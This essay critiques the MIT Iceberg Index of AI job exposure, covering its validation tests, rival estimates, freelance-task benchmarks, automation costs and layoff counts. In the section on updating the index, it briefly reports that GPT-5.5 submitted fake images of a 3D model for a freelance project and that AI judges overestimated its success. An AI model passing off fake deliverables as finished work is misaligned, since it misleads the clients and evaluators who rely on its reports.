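The co-authors from the other two states are DeAndrea Salvador, who lists the North Carolina General Assembly as an affiliation, and Teddy Wright and Alice Schwarze, who list Utah's Office of AI Policy. That office recommends policy to the legislature, and Schwarze is now one of its two heads of research, according to its *Meet the Staff* page. Having officials on the team may well have made the index more useful to governments. But each of the first three states to use it had a co-author in a public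 role, so their interest is weak evidence that a government not involved in the study would find it convincing.

Utah took several steps on AI in 2026, but it is hard to credit the index with any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Announces Pro-Human AI Task Force Members* (2026) introduced a group from government, industry and universities meant to keep AI under human guidance. The department's *Pro-Human AI Initiative* reports that Governor Spencer Cox signed an executive order on October 30 on state agencies' use of AI, which includes training for workers. A state could take both steps without knowing its Iceberg score. North Carolina's involvement is most visible in the research, through Salvador and the project's early estimates for the state.

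Chopra and colleagues want governments to use the index to decide where to spend money on training and infrastructure, and they point to the sums that states are already committing. Virginia, for example, has set aside $1.1 billion to train 32,000 AI graduates. The index could show how exposed Virginia's finance workers are, but not whether more AI graduates would help those workers or whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Answering those questions would take the simulations that the team has promised but not yet published.

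In 2026 MIT Media Lab wrote that "multiple US states" were using the index "to monitor workforce disruption", but did not name them. Monitoring requires repeated measurements, but the project has so far published only one set of national and state scores. The GitLab grant will pay for regular updates, which should help. But a state's score could rise because companies had listed more AI tools, even if no employer in the state had started using them. To monitor disruption, a state would also have to track hiring and layoffs.

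## How well the study's own tests support the estimate

Chopra and colleagues compared their method with outside data in two ways. They checked whether workers tend to move between occupations that the method treats as similar, and reported a score of 85%. They also checked whether the states with the most exposed technology work use Anthropic's Claude the most, and reported 69% agreement. They describe the results as "strong empirical validation". But neither comparison tests whether the AI tools can do the work attributed to them in the index, and the first may be partly circular.

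### Similar occupations and career moves

The index describes every occupation by its skills, so the descriptions need to be reasonably accurate. To test them, Chopra and colleagues turned each occupation's O*NET profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar occupations. They calculated a similarity score for each of the roughly 425,000 pairs of occupations and compared the highest-scoring pairs with data on career transitions. If bookkeepers often become payroll clerks, for example, those two occupations should have similar embeddings.

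The authors explain the resulting 85% in two different ways. In the main text they call it recall, meaning that 85% of common career moves are between occupations that the method rates as highly similar. The caption of the accompanying chart instead describes precision, meaning that 85% of the pairs that the method rates as highly similar match an observed career move. The table uses two invented tests on 10,000 pairs of occupations to show how much the two measures can differ.

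| | Loose cutoff | Strict cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that workers commonly move between | 100 | 100 |
| Pairs the method rates highly similar | 500 | 20 |
| Pairs in both groups | 85 | 17 |
| Recall | 85% | 17% |
| Precision | 17% | 85% |

With the loose cutoff, the method finds most of the real moves, but more than 400 of its 500 picks are wrong. With the strict cutoff, nearly all its picks are right, but it misses 83 of the 100 moves.

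The 85% is probably recall, meaning the share of observed moves that were within highly similar pairs, because the chart is a pie chart divided by level of similarity, and the whole pie would then be all the observed moves. Recall means little without the number of pairs that passed the cutoff, since a method that rated every pair as highly similar would score 100%. The text mentions the "top percentile" of pairs, which would be about 4,300 of them. If that was the cutoff, 85% is impressive, because a random 1% of pairs would include only about 1% of the moves.

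The caption, however, gives the cutoff as a similarity score above 80%. How strict that is depends on how similarity is measured. Harris and Dahlke (2025), in *Updates to Related Occupations for the O*NET Program*, measured similarity between occupations in several ways. When they compared ratings of knowledge, the average pair scored 0.92 out of 1, so almost every pair would pass an 80% cutoff. When they compared descriptions of the work, the average was 0.30, so very few pairs would pass. Chopra and colleagues do not describe their embeddings in enough detail to show which of these results their scores are closer to.

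### The source of the career data

A bigger problem is that the data on career moves may not record people changing jobs. Chopra and colleagues call the moves "observed worker mobility patterns" that are independent of their method, and cite O*NET as the source. But the O*NET files that best fit this description contain calculated similarities between occupations.

One candidate is a file that suggests moves people could make, listing up to ten related occupations for each occupation. According to O*NET's *Career Changers Matrix*, these occupations use similar skills and experience, and workers "may transfer" between them with little extra preparation. In *The Development and Evaluation of a New O*NET Related Occupations Matrix*, Allen, Waugh and colleagues (2012) describe the algorithms they developed to match occupations to a worker's existing skills, education and experience.

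O*NET's newer list of related occupations has the same limitation. Harris and Dahlke scored each pair of occupations on what people do, what they know and what their jobs are called, weighting the three equally. Staff at the O*NET center then reviewed the lists for 635 occupations and replaced 190 of the 6,350 entries, or about 3%, so almost all of the final entries came from the calculation.

If the team used either file, it compared two similarity measures built from O*NET, so a high score would be unsurprising. The overlap would not be complete, since the newer list also uses job titles, so the test could still show that the embeddings are competently made, but not that they reflect how workers actually move between jobs.

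Chopra and colleagues do not name the file, so they may have had better data. Elsewhere, they cite research that used job postings and résumés to study 62 million workers. Job histories of that kind would have provided a much stronger test.

Even a perfect score on a test based on career moves would support only part of the 11.7% estimate. It would show that the method correctly identifies occupations with similar work, such as bookkeepers and payroll clerks. The estimate also depends on whether software advertised for bookkeeping can do the job, and career moves provide no evidence about this.

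### State rankings and the use of Claude

The data on Claude come from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), which uses a sample of 1 million conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude, about 208,000 of them from the United States. The researchers divided each state's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Utah scored 3.78, meaning that people there used Claude nearly four times as much as the state's working-age population would predict. The researchers then sorted the 50 states and the District of Columbia into four tiers of 13, 12, 13 and 13.

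Chopra and colleagues merged the two middle tiers and compared the resulting three groups with a similar grouping by Surface Index. They call the groups "balanced", although the middle one has 25 members and the others 13 each. They found that 69% of states were in the same group on both measures, including 8 of the 13 with the highest Claude use and 9 of the 13 with the lowest. That is 35 of the 51, so the other 18 matches were in the middle group.

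Some states would match by luck. If both rankings have groups of 13, 25 and 13, and one of them is in random order, the expected agreement is:

(13/51)² + (25/51)² + (13/51)² = 963/2,601, or about 37%

Chance would produce matches in about 19 states, so 35 is much better than chance. The result is strongest at the two ends, with eight and nine matches, where chance would produce only about three in each group. Overall, agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect.

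The authors' interpretation of the mismatches is less convincing. The index was high compared with Claude use in 18% of states, including Texas and North Carolina, and low in 13%. They conclude that the index rarely underestimates and that the asymmetry "validates the Index as a leading indicator". But these percentages correspond to about nine and seven states, a difference of only two.

If the groups are the same size in both rankings, a state can be a group higher on the Surface Index than on Claude use only if another is lower. Nine states are too high and seven are too low, so to balance, two of the seven must be off by two groups. The reported numbers therefore imply that two of the states with the highest Claude use are in the lowest group on the index. These two underestimates are the index's largest errors.

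The team would need later data to show that the index is a leading indicator. It could check whether Claude use grew faster in Texas and North Carolina than in other states that started at a similar level. Growth alone would not be enough evidence, because Anthropic (2026) has since found that usage rates in US states are converging. States with low use may be catching up regardless of what work their residents do.

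Income could also explain part of the 69% agreement. Appel and colleagues found that a state with 1% higher GDP per person tends to have 1.8% higher Claude use, although income explains less than half of the differences in use between states. Richer states may have more programmers and more people who try new software. Chopra and colleagues do not report whether income, or the share of workers in technology occupations, would match Claude use just as well. The Surface Index covers only technology occupations, so a count of technology workers would probably rank the states in roughly the same order.

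Claude use is also an imperfect measure of AI use at work. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of the conversations, but Americans were more likely than users elsewhere to ask for help with cooking, relationships and travel. Anthropic also notes that coding does not dominate in the states with the highest use. People in the District of Columbia, which had the highest use per person, were especially likely to use Claude to edit documents and search for information. These tasks are closer to the office work in the Iceberg Index than to the technology work in the Surface Index.

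### The 11.7% has no test of its own

The comparison with Claude therefore tests the 2.2% figure, not the 11.7%. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on AI use comes from the technology sector and may not apply elsewhere. But in their conclusion they present the 11.7% figure and then cite the validation as confirmation of "plausible workforce patterns", so readers could easily think the larger figure has passed a test.

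The few published state scores suggest that the Iceberg Index would match Claude use less closely. Virginia and Iowa have almost the same Iceberg score, but Virginia is in the highest tier for Claude use and Iowa is in the lowest. California has the third-highest Claude use per person but a lower Iceberg score than South Dakota. Utah, however, is high on both, and these are too few states to support a firm conclusion.

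A poor match between the index and current AI use would not prove the index wrong, because the index should pick up exposure before employers adopt AI. But if any mismatch can be explained as hidden exposure, no comparison with current use could count against the index, so a good match is not strong support for it.

Chopra reasons similarly in his January 2026 essay. He treats the index's weak relationship with GDP, income and unemployment as what we should expect if his argument is right, but random scores would also be weakly related to those measures.

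Better tests were possible with existing data. Appel and colleagues published figures on Claude use for individual O*NET tasks, including use by businesses that connect their own software to the model. The Iceberg team could have checked whether people use Claude more for the accounting tasks that the index counts as exposed than for other accounting tasks. This would have avoided most of the problem with rich and poor states, though it would still have measured use rather than ability.

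The most useful test would be to pick a few hundred tools from the catalog at random and have experienced workers try them. If 90% of the tools could perform the skills the index assigns to them, the 11.7% estimate would be much more credible. If only half could, the estimate would probably be too high, although some skills would still count because another tool covers them.

### An upper bound or a conservative estimate?

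Several of the team's choices push the estimate up, and others push it down.

| Choice | Likely effect on the 11.7% |
|---|---|
| AI needs to show a skill in only one context | Raises it |
| Skills shown in one occupation transfer to others | Raises it |
| Tools need not meet a standard of quality or cost | Raises it |
| The index leaves out robots | Lowers it |
| Only packaged tools count, not everything a model can do | Lowers it |

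The assumption that skills transfer may affect the estimate most. If summarizing counts as a single skill, a tool that can summarize customer reviews for a marketing department also adds to the exposure of lawyers who read contracts and nurses who read patients' records. Contracts and patients' records require different background knowledge, and missing a detail in them can do much more harm. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption makes their result an upper bound and that it "may overestimate near-term exposure" if tools are hard to adapt. They suggest varying the assumption in later scenarios but publish only one national estimate.

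They also call the index a conservative estimate of immediate exposure, because it counts products that are already available rather than everything the newest models can do. Both descriptions can be right if they refer to different things. The index could be an upper bound on what the cataloged tools can do, because it assumes they work wherever the skill appears, and still be a conservative estimate of what all AI can do, including robots and models that nobody has yet built into a product.

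But the team applies both descriptions to exposure in the near term, and one number can't be both too high and too low. Suppose a quarter of the exposed wages depends on transfers that would fail in practice. Removing those wages would reduce the estimate from 11.7% to 8.8%. If including the missing tools then added four percentage points, the correct figure would be 12.8%, and the published one would be too low. If it added only one point, the correct figure would be 9.8%, and the published one would be too high. The team has not measured either adjustment, so the 11.7% can't be relied on as a maximum or a minimum.

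Other researchers have shown that such choices of method can nearly double the apparent exposure of the same workers. Mouchel and colleagues calculated several versions of their exposure measure and compared them with an earlier benchmark. For 26 million workers in occupations with median pay of roughly $30,000 to $38,000, average exposure ranges from 0.21 to 0.40 across the versions they report.

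The average for Chopra and colleagues' main index is above the benchmark's when tasks that need extra software get no credit, but below it when those tasks get even a quarter credit. They do not publish a comparable range, although they report some states' scores to two decimal places.

### Criticism and the authors' replies

Much of the published criticism by economists and other researchers is about exposure measures in general. But Putka and colleagues examined this index and had difficulty tracing its 32,000 skills, which is one of the few specific technical objections. Some journalists have also questioned the study directly.

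Gizmodo's *MIT Report Claims 11.7% of U.S. Labor Can Be Replaced* says it is unclear how the model accounts for the fact that people often work outside their job descriptions, deal with unusual situations and handle the social side of a job. The index can reflect some of the social side, because O*NET rates social skills and an occupation's score is lower if no tool covers one of its skills. But it can't include work that O*NET doesn't record, such as a receptionist's knowledge of which patients will need help filling in a form. Chopra and colleagues partly reply in their FAQ, where they write that a high score does not mean an occupation will be automated. That is a fair warning about how to use the score, but it doesn't address the objection that the score may be too high.

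Gizmodo also criticizes the study's appeal to urgency. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is correlational and does not prove that exposure leads to any outcome, but add that "policymakers cannot wait for causal evidence of disruption before preparing responses". A state that waits for mass layoffs will indeed start its training programs too late. That is a reason to act on a rough estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. Chopra and colleagues also call the index "the best available prospective indicator" without comparing it with any earlier exposure index.

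In *AI & Jobs*, the advocacy group TechEquity reviewed 28 widely cited publications on AI and jobs. Thirteen found that AI is causing or will cause significant job displacement, and more than half of those 13 used an AI model to judge whether AI could do the tasks. The objection to relying on an AI model's judgment also applies to the Iceberg Index, because a language model matched the tools to skills, and the human review of its answers is only a partial safeguard.

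TechEquity also objects to treating a job as a list of separate tasks. An insurance clerk who types in claims may notice that two of them describe the same accident, and an employer that automates the typing could lose that check. Chopra defends measuring skills by arguing that the work inside a job changes before the job disappears. This is a good reason to look inside jobs, but it doesn't answer the objection that tasks depend on each other.

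TechEquity's remaining objection is that exposure studies assume employers will replace a worker whose tasks AI can do. Chopra and colleagues do not assume this, so the objection applies more to some of the coverage of their study than to the study itself.

Cost is another common objection. Fortune (2025) cited earlier work from MIT's computer science laboratory, which found that fully replacing people with AI was still too expensive or impractical for many roles, even where AI could do the tasks. Chopra and colleagues state that the index leaves out economic incentives, so the 11.7% can include work that no employer would currently pay to have AI do.

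The broadest criticism comes from the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas, who thinks the data tools economists commonly use to estimate job disruption may be deeply inadequate, according to Developments Today's *The AI jobs debate may be running ahead of its evidence*. The article describes the main problem as too much reliance on task exposure. Chopra and colleagues would agree that exposure differs from job loss, but they are more confident that a map of exposure can help governments plan.

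As of early December 2026, the study remains a preprint and does not appear to have been peer reviewed. The arXiv version softens some of the October 2025 report's wording, for example by changing "automates" to "transforms" in describing AI's effect on quality control in car plants. It keeps the same two tests, their results and both explanations of the 85% figure.

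## Other measures of how much work AI can do

On November 25, 2025, the day before CNBC reported the MIT figure of 11.7%, the consulting firm McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of the hours Americans work. In 2026 a research center at Tufts University projected that AI would put 9.3 million US jobs at risk. The three figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Better evidence on what AI can do comes from researchers who gave AI systems work and asked people to judge the results.

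### Hours, wages and jobs

*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that software agents and robots together could perform tasks that take up 57% of US work hours. *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours* (Ozimek, 2025) puts the share for software agents alone at 44%, which leaves 13 percentage points for robots. The estimate doesn't depend on further breakthroughs in technology, but it assumes that companies redesign their workflows around automation. A bank that only gave its analysts a chatbot would automate much less.

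Robotics and Automation News (2025) quotes the McKinsey team as stressing that the 57% figure is "not a forecast of job losses". Fortune was less precise in the headline of Lichtenberg (2025), *McKinsey explains why AI won’t take your job*, writing that AI "can already automate" 57% of work hours and leaving out the redesign.

The Tufts researchers tried to estimate job losses directly. The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index* estimates that 9.3 million jobs are at risk over the next two to five years, with a plausible range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million. The 9.3 million figure assumes a middling pace of AI adoption. It equals about 6% of the 151 million workers in the Iceberg study, and the range equals 2% to 13%. Search Engine Journal's *New AI Jobs Index Ranks 784 Occupations By Loss Risk* reports that writers, computer programmers and web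 designers are at the top of the index's ranking of 784 occupations.

The Fletcher School describes the index as a measure of actual vulnerability to job loss, not just exposure. This is too strong, because the index is a projection about jobs that people still have. Its appendix, Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, maps exposure using scores from three earlier studies, two of them from 2018. The top of the index's range is seven times the bottom, which indicates how little is known about the pace of adoption.

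| Estimate | Result | Unit | What counts as "can do" | Adoption modeled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceberg Index (Chopra and colleagues) | 11.7% | Wage value | A listed software tool covers the skill | No |
| McKinsey (Yee and colleagues) | 57%, or 44% without robots | Work hours | Current technology could do the work if firms redesigned their workflows | No |
| Tufts (The Fletcher School) | 9.3 million | Jobs | AI puts the job at risk within two to five years | Yes, as scenarios |

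The choice of unit can greatly change the result. Suppose an office has two full-time workers, one paid $25 an hour and the other $100, and AI can do half of the lower-paid worker's job and none of the other's. AI can then do 25% of the office's hours but only 10% of its wage value, and the number of jobs at risk is zero or one, depending on whether a job counts as at risk when AI can do half of it.

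But measuring hours instead of pay probably explains little of the gap between McKinsey's and MIT's estimates. For 44% of hours to equal 11.7% of pay, the hours that AI agents could do would have to pay only about a sixth as much as the rest, which is implausible for work done largely in offices. The gap more likely comes from different thresholds, since Chopra and colleagues required a product that someone had already listed, while the McKinsey team imagined companies rebuilt around the technology.

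### Experienced workers judge AI's answers

Neither estimate involved giving AI any work to do. FutureTech, an MIT research group separate from the Iceberg team, gave AI work tasks on a large scale. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started with the 18,786 tasks in a version of O*NET. They used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks on which a language model might cut a worker's time by at least 10%. That left 11,768 tasks, or 63%. Most of the excluded tasks were physical.

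A newer model, GPT-5, then turned each task into realistic assignments of about 150 words that contained all the information needed to complete them. The team gave these assignments to 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 and limited each answer to 700 words.

The team recruited judges through an online survey platform. All were US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each judge first confirmed that an assignment was realistic, then rated answers from five models without knowing that AI had written them. The scale ran from 1, for work that someone would have to redo from scratch, to 9, for superior work. A 7 meant that a manager would find the answer minimally sufficient without edits, and the team counted ratings of 7 or higher as successes. The team discarded and replaced about 43% of the judges' responses it first collected, because of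 failed attention checks and other signs of carelessness.

By July 2026 the team had 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks. The judges accepted 60% of the answers as minimally sufficient. This average includes weak models from 2023, so it understates what the best models could do even in 2025. But minimally sufficient is a low standard. For a task that takes a person three hours, the curves in the first version of the paper imply a success rate of about 60% at that standard, 49% for average quality and 25% for superior quality.

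Mertens and colleagues were most interested in how success changes with the length of a task. They fitted this equation:

Success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀T))

T is the time a person needs for the task, a sets the general level of success, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The team estimates b at −0.27, which means that if AI succeeds at a task 60% of the time, it would succeed about 53% of the time at one that takes a person ten times as long. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found a much steeper b of −1.08 on software and research tasks, which would reduce 60% to about 34%.

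If the slope is steep, AI can go from failing at tasks of a certain length to succeeding at them within a short time, so workers get little warning. The paper calls this a crashing wave. If the slope is shallow, AI improves gradually at short and long tasks alike, which the paper calls a rising tide. Its results fit a rising tide. They probably differ from METR's because the tasks are of a different kind, since a program either works or doesn't, while a letter to a customer can be acceptable in many ways.

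In the version the team released in March 2026, which used 17,000 ratings, AI's success rate on tasks that take people three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025. The team projected that if that pace continued, AI would succeed at most text-based tasks 80% to 95% of the time by 2029. With the larger set of ratings, the projection became 88% to 97% by 2030. Both ranges are for minimally sufficient work. The 2030 range for superior work is 78% to 91%.

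The authors regard these projections as an upper bound, because the growth in computing power that has driven progress may slow. They also expect near-perfect results to take several years longer, perhaps until 2035 for work of average quality. An error rate of 5% may be fine for a first draft but would be far too high for paying insurance claims.

Judges accepted 64% of answers in office and administrative support and 56% in computer and mathematical occupations, which supports the Iceberg Index's main argument that office work is as exposed to AI as technology work, though less visibly. But the computing tasks took people 20 hours on average and the office tasks three, and by the equation above, that difference in length could explain more than half of the gap in acceptance rates.

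These results can't be compared directly with the Iceberg Index's 11.7%. Sixty percent of the 63% of tasks that passed the first screening is about 38% of all O*NET tasks, more than three times the Iceberg figure, but that calculation gives a rare task in a small occupation the same weight as a daily task in a large one. It also assumes that somebody has already gathered the facts needed for each task. An insurance clerk rarely receives a claim with every relevant detail in a 150-word summary, and Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their method excludes work that depends on opening files, using other software or going back and forth with people.

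### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a much harder test, in which AI agents attempt complete projects that clients might pay a freelancer to do. The team, mostly from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, bought past work from freelancers on Upwork and added some projects from other sources. The 240 projects include product designs, animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

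Each agent received the same written brief and files as the freelancer. Three people then compared its work with the freelancer's and decided, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1%, and GPT-5 reached 1.7%. The projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so they were cheaper than average. Nearly half of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. One common failure was delivering an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did best at audio editing, simple images, reports and interactive charts.

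These results date from about the same time as the newest models in the FutureTech survey, where judges accepted 60% of answers. The length of the work explains little of the gap, because the FutureTech equation predicts a drop of only about four percentage points from a typical survey task to a typical freelance project. The freelance projects required agents to use files, images and specialist software, and their work had to match a professional's, not just satisfy a manager. A worker who mostly writes short answers from complete information was therefore much more exposed in 2025 than one who delivers finished products.

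Agents have improved substantially since then. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, followed the index through July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record to 4.17%, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 16.1%, about twice the rate of the next model. Fable 5 completed its run on only 218 of the 240 projects, but its rate would still be 14.6% if it had failed the other 22.

Part of that improvement came from changes the Center for AI Safety made to the agents' setup, not from better models. It added a second agent that played a demanding client, opening the finished files and sending the work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget for each project was up to $150 for Fable 5 and up to $50 for the other models. The gains are still real, because a company could use the same setup.

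In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, more than sixteen times the best result of thirteen months earlier, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score gives little sign so far of the slowdown that Mertens and colleagues thought might make progress slower than they projected.

Even so, Fable 5.2 fails at more than half of the projects, and the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team. Staff at the research group Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from their own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard the staff expect of an employee. An agent that can finish two projects in five is useful to a freelancer or an agency, but it can't yet replace a colleague who has to handle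 whatever work comes in.

### How the 11.7% has aged

The Iceberg Index is based on a 2025 catalog of AI tools, from a time when the best agent could complete one in forty freelance projects. An updated index would almost certainly be higher, because new tools can only add skills to the total. The 11.7% figure therefore probably understates what AI can do now.

It is harder to work out how much too low the index is. The sixteenfold rise in the automation rate does not mean that the index should rise nearly as much, because the index had already given AI full credit for many things it did badly. For example, if the 2025 catalog had a video generator, the index may have counted video production as something AI could do, even though agents were submitting eight-second videos at the time. In that case, a generator that makes a good eight-minute video would add nothing to the score.

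The index is therefore least sensitive to the most important AI progress since 2025, which is that AI now does many of the same things much more reliably. This has made some of the original estimate more believable. The objection that a listed tool may not work well enough still applies to many tools, but it is weaker now that the best models can complete much more of the work from start to finish.

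An updated index would need a measure of quality as well as a newer catalog. Chopra and colleagues could score each skill from 0 to 1, based on how often experienced people accept AI's work. They should not use another AI model as the judge. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges on the freelance projects, the judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold, according to 新智元. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the 3D model could have noticed.

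### Whether automation pays

An employer also has to decide whether using AI is cheaper than paying people. Svanberg, Li and colleagues studied this question in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024) for computer vision, software that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks that such software might do, such as checking products for defects, and asked people familiar with the tasks how accurate a system would need to be. They then estimated the cost of building and running the system over five years and compared it with the cost of the workers' time.

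Their example is a bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their work checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save roughly $14,000 a year. In the team's standard estimate, a custom system would cost $1.77 million to set up and $243,000 a year to maintain, not including data and computing. Even a bare-bones version, with free data and computing, would cost $165,000 to set up and $123,000 a year to maintain, so the bakery would lose money by automating the checks.

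Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming. Automation would save companies money on only 23% of that, or 0.4% of all pay. Even bare-bones systems would raise the 23% to only 49%. The rest was not worth automating, mainly because most companies have too few people doing any one task to recover the cost of a system. *The last mile problem in AI*, published by Brookings and written by some of the same researchers, predicted a burst of automation where it already saved money, followed by a slower phase as companies waited for costs to fall or for new business models.

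These estimates assume that each company builds its own system, but that is necessary much less often now. Companies increasingly start with general models that already perform reasonably well, as Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) note in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a later study from the same MIT group. A bakery could send a photograph of its flour to a model that millions of others use, and pay only for its own use.

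Li and colleagues also allow for partial automation, in which AI does some of a task and a person does the rest. Making a good system nearly perfect can cost far more than making it good did, so a company often saves the most by stopping early and keeping people for the difficult cases. They find that about 11% of pay for vision tasks is worth automating when companies act alone, mostly through partial automation. The share rises sharply when many companies use the same system. The 11% figure is close to the Iceberg Index's 11.7% only by coincidence, since if vision tasks still account for 1.6% of all pay, 11% of that is only about 0.2% of all pay.

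The freelance projects give a rough idea of how quickly the costs are changing for other kinds of work. In July 2026, 16.1% of Fable 5's projects were acceptable. If it had used its full $150 on every project, each accepted one would have cost about $930, more than the $633 a freelancer charged on average. At Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3%, the same spending would come to about $360 per accepted project. The true figures may be lower, because $150 was a ceiling and Anthropic charges less for Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor. But these estimates leave out the time spent checking every result and the price of a freelancer for the projects that the AI gets wrong.

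## How job cuts attributed to AI are counted

Employers don't have to report replacing staff with AI, so Challenger, Gray & Christmas can count only the cuts that employers announce. In 2025 it counted 54,836 job cuts for which employers cited AI. More than half of these came from one month, and probably from one company.

### What goes into the monthly report

Researchers at Challenger, Gray & Christmas find planned cuts in public statements and government filings, according to HR Dive, a trade publication for personnel managers. The filings probably include the notices that federal law requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days before a large layoff. In October 2025 the firm tracked nearly 450 plans with a total of 153,074 cuts, according to its *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025). The average was about 340 cuts per plan, but the delivery company UPS alone accounted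 for 48,000, according to the firm's chief executive, John Challenger, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

A guide to the Challenger report by the exchange operator CME Group advises investors to treat the count with caution, partly because it combines near-term plans with distant ones, and layoffs with jobs left unfilled when people leave. The count also omits jobs that a company cuts in small batches over a long period. It is not seasonally adjusted, so a fall from October to December may partly reflect the time of year.

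The count doesn't include jobs that employers leave unfilled without announcing it. It can also be too high, because an employer may announce 1,000 cuts and make only 600. Challenger's monthly tables don't show how many of the announced cuts employers later carried out.

In November 2025 senators planned a bill that would make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs, according to PYMNTS's *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to 175% Yearly Jump in Layoffs*. Such a law could reveal some unannounced layoffs, though the figures would still depend on the reasons employers gave.

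### Compared with all US layoffs

The closest official figure comes from the Labor Department's Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, which asks a sample of employers each month how many people they laid off or discharged. It covers job losses that have happened, whether or not employers announced them. It includes people whose seasonal work ended and people fired for poor performance, but not those who quit or retired.

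The survey recorded at least 1.5 million layoffs and discharges in a typical month of 2025, or 18 million a year. Challenger's 1.2 million announced cuts equal about 7% of that annual total, and the cuts attributed to AI equal 0.3%. Fortune (2026) used a report by the consultancy Oxford Economics to make a similar point, that the AI count is small compared with the whole labor market.

The 0.3% helps in judging the size of the headline number, but it isn't the share of layoffs that AI caused, because the survey doesn't record whether AI was involved. The survey also includes so much ordinary turnover, such as shops letting Christmas staff go in January, that even a serious wave of AI layoffs in offices might add only a few percent to the total.

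### One reason for each cut

The year-end report from Challenger, Gray & Christmas sorts the 2025 job cuts into 28 categories by reason, including one for employers that gave none. The categories add up to the year's total of 1,206,374, so the firm must count each cut under only one reason. Employers often give several, and the reports don't explain how the firm chooses one.

In January 2026, for example, UPS announced 30,000 cuts after severing ties with Amazon. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January* (2026) lists 30,784 cuts under "Contract Loss", so the firm almost certainly counted all the UPS cuts in that category.

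Dow, a chemical manufacturer, announced cuts in the same month and attributed them partly to AI, according to CBS News' *Layoffs jumped in January as companies pull back on hiring* (2026). Dow accounted for most of the chemical industry's 4,701 cuts. Across all industries, employers cited AI for 7,624 cuts. If Challenger treated Dow's plan as it seems to have treated UPS's, that one plan, which had several causes, probably made up more than half of the month's AI count.

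Filing each cut under only one reason can also make the AI count too low. Amazon announced 16,000 cuts that January, and Challenger can't have filed them all under AI, because its AI total was less than half that number. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said the cuts appeared to have more to do with over-hiring and layers of management, although Amazon's chief executive had warned that AI would eliminate jobs. If AI played a smaller part in the decision, the AI count would omit it.

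Even when an employer cites AI for job cuts, AI may not be doing the work. CBS News (2026) reports that some technology companies say they are spending less on staff so they can spend more on AI. Andy Challenger believes the money for those roles is going to AI whether or not AI replaces the individual jobs. A company that dismisses 500 people to help pay for a data center could reasonably cite AI, but the cuts would not be displacement, because no software has taken over those workers' tasks.

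### AI's share of the 2025 cuts

The largest category in 2025 was "DOGE Actions", the Department of Government Efficiency's cuts to the federal workforce and its contractors. The table shows the largest categories and "Technological Update (possibly AI)", which may include some AI cuts.

| Reason | Announced cuts, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE Actions | 293,753 | 24.4% |
| Market and economic conditions | 253,206 | 21.0% |
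| Closing of stores, units or departments | 191,480 | 15.9% |
| Restructuring | 133,611 | 11.1% |
| Cost-cutting | 81,392 | 6.7% |
| Artificial intelligence | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| Technological Update (possibly AI) | 20,219 | 1.7% |
| All other categories | 177,877 | 14.7% |

Counting all "Technological Update" cuts as AI cuts gives 75,055, or 6.2% of the total. The economics blog Econbrowser (2026) makes the same calculation and describes it as deliberately favorable to the case that AI is eliminating jobs. The federal cuts made the 2025 total unusually large, which lowers AI's share. Without "DOGE Actions", that share is 6.0%, or 8.2% with "Technological Update" included.

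By the end of June 2025, Challenger had recorded about 20,000 technology-related job cuts, with only 75 of them explicitly attributed to AI. The firm's "Technological Update" category ended the year at 20,219, so it can have grown very little after June. Cuts attributed to AI rose from 75 to 54,836 in the second half of the year.

Employers may have started to use AI in earnest that summer, but they may also have become more willing to mention it. In mid-2025 Andy Challenger suspected that some AI cuts were being labeled "technological update", and said that companies might avoid naming AI because they "don't want press on it". By February 2026 he was describing the opposite incentive, saying that "the market appears to be rewarding companies that mention it". If employers' incentives changed that much in half a year, the count could have risen sharply without a similar rise in AI's effect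 on jobs.

### October 2025

The monthly reports show how unevenly the AI total built up.

| Period in 2025 | AI-cited cuts | Share of the year's AI total |
|---|---|---|
| January to June | 75 | 0.1% |
| July to September | 17,300 | 31.5% |
| October | 31,039 | 56.6% |
| November | 6,280 | 11.5% |
| December | 142 | 0.3% |

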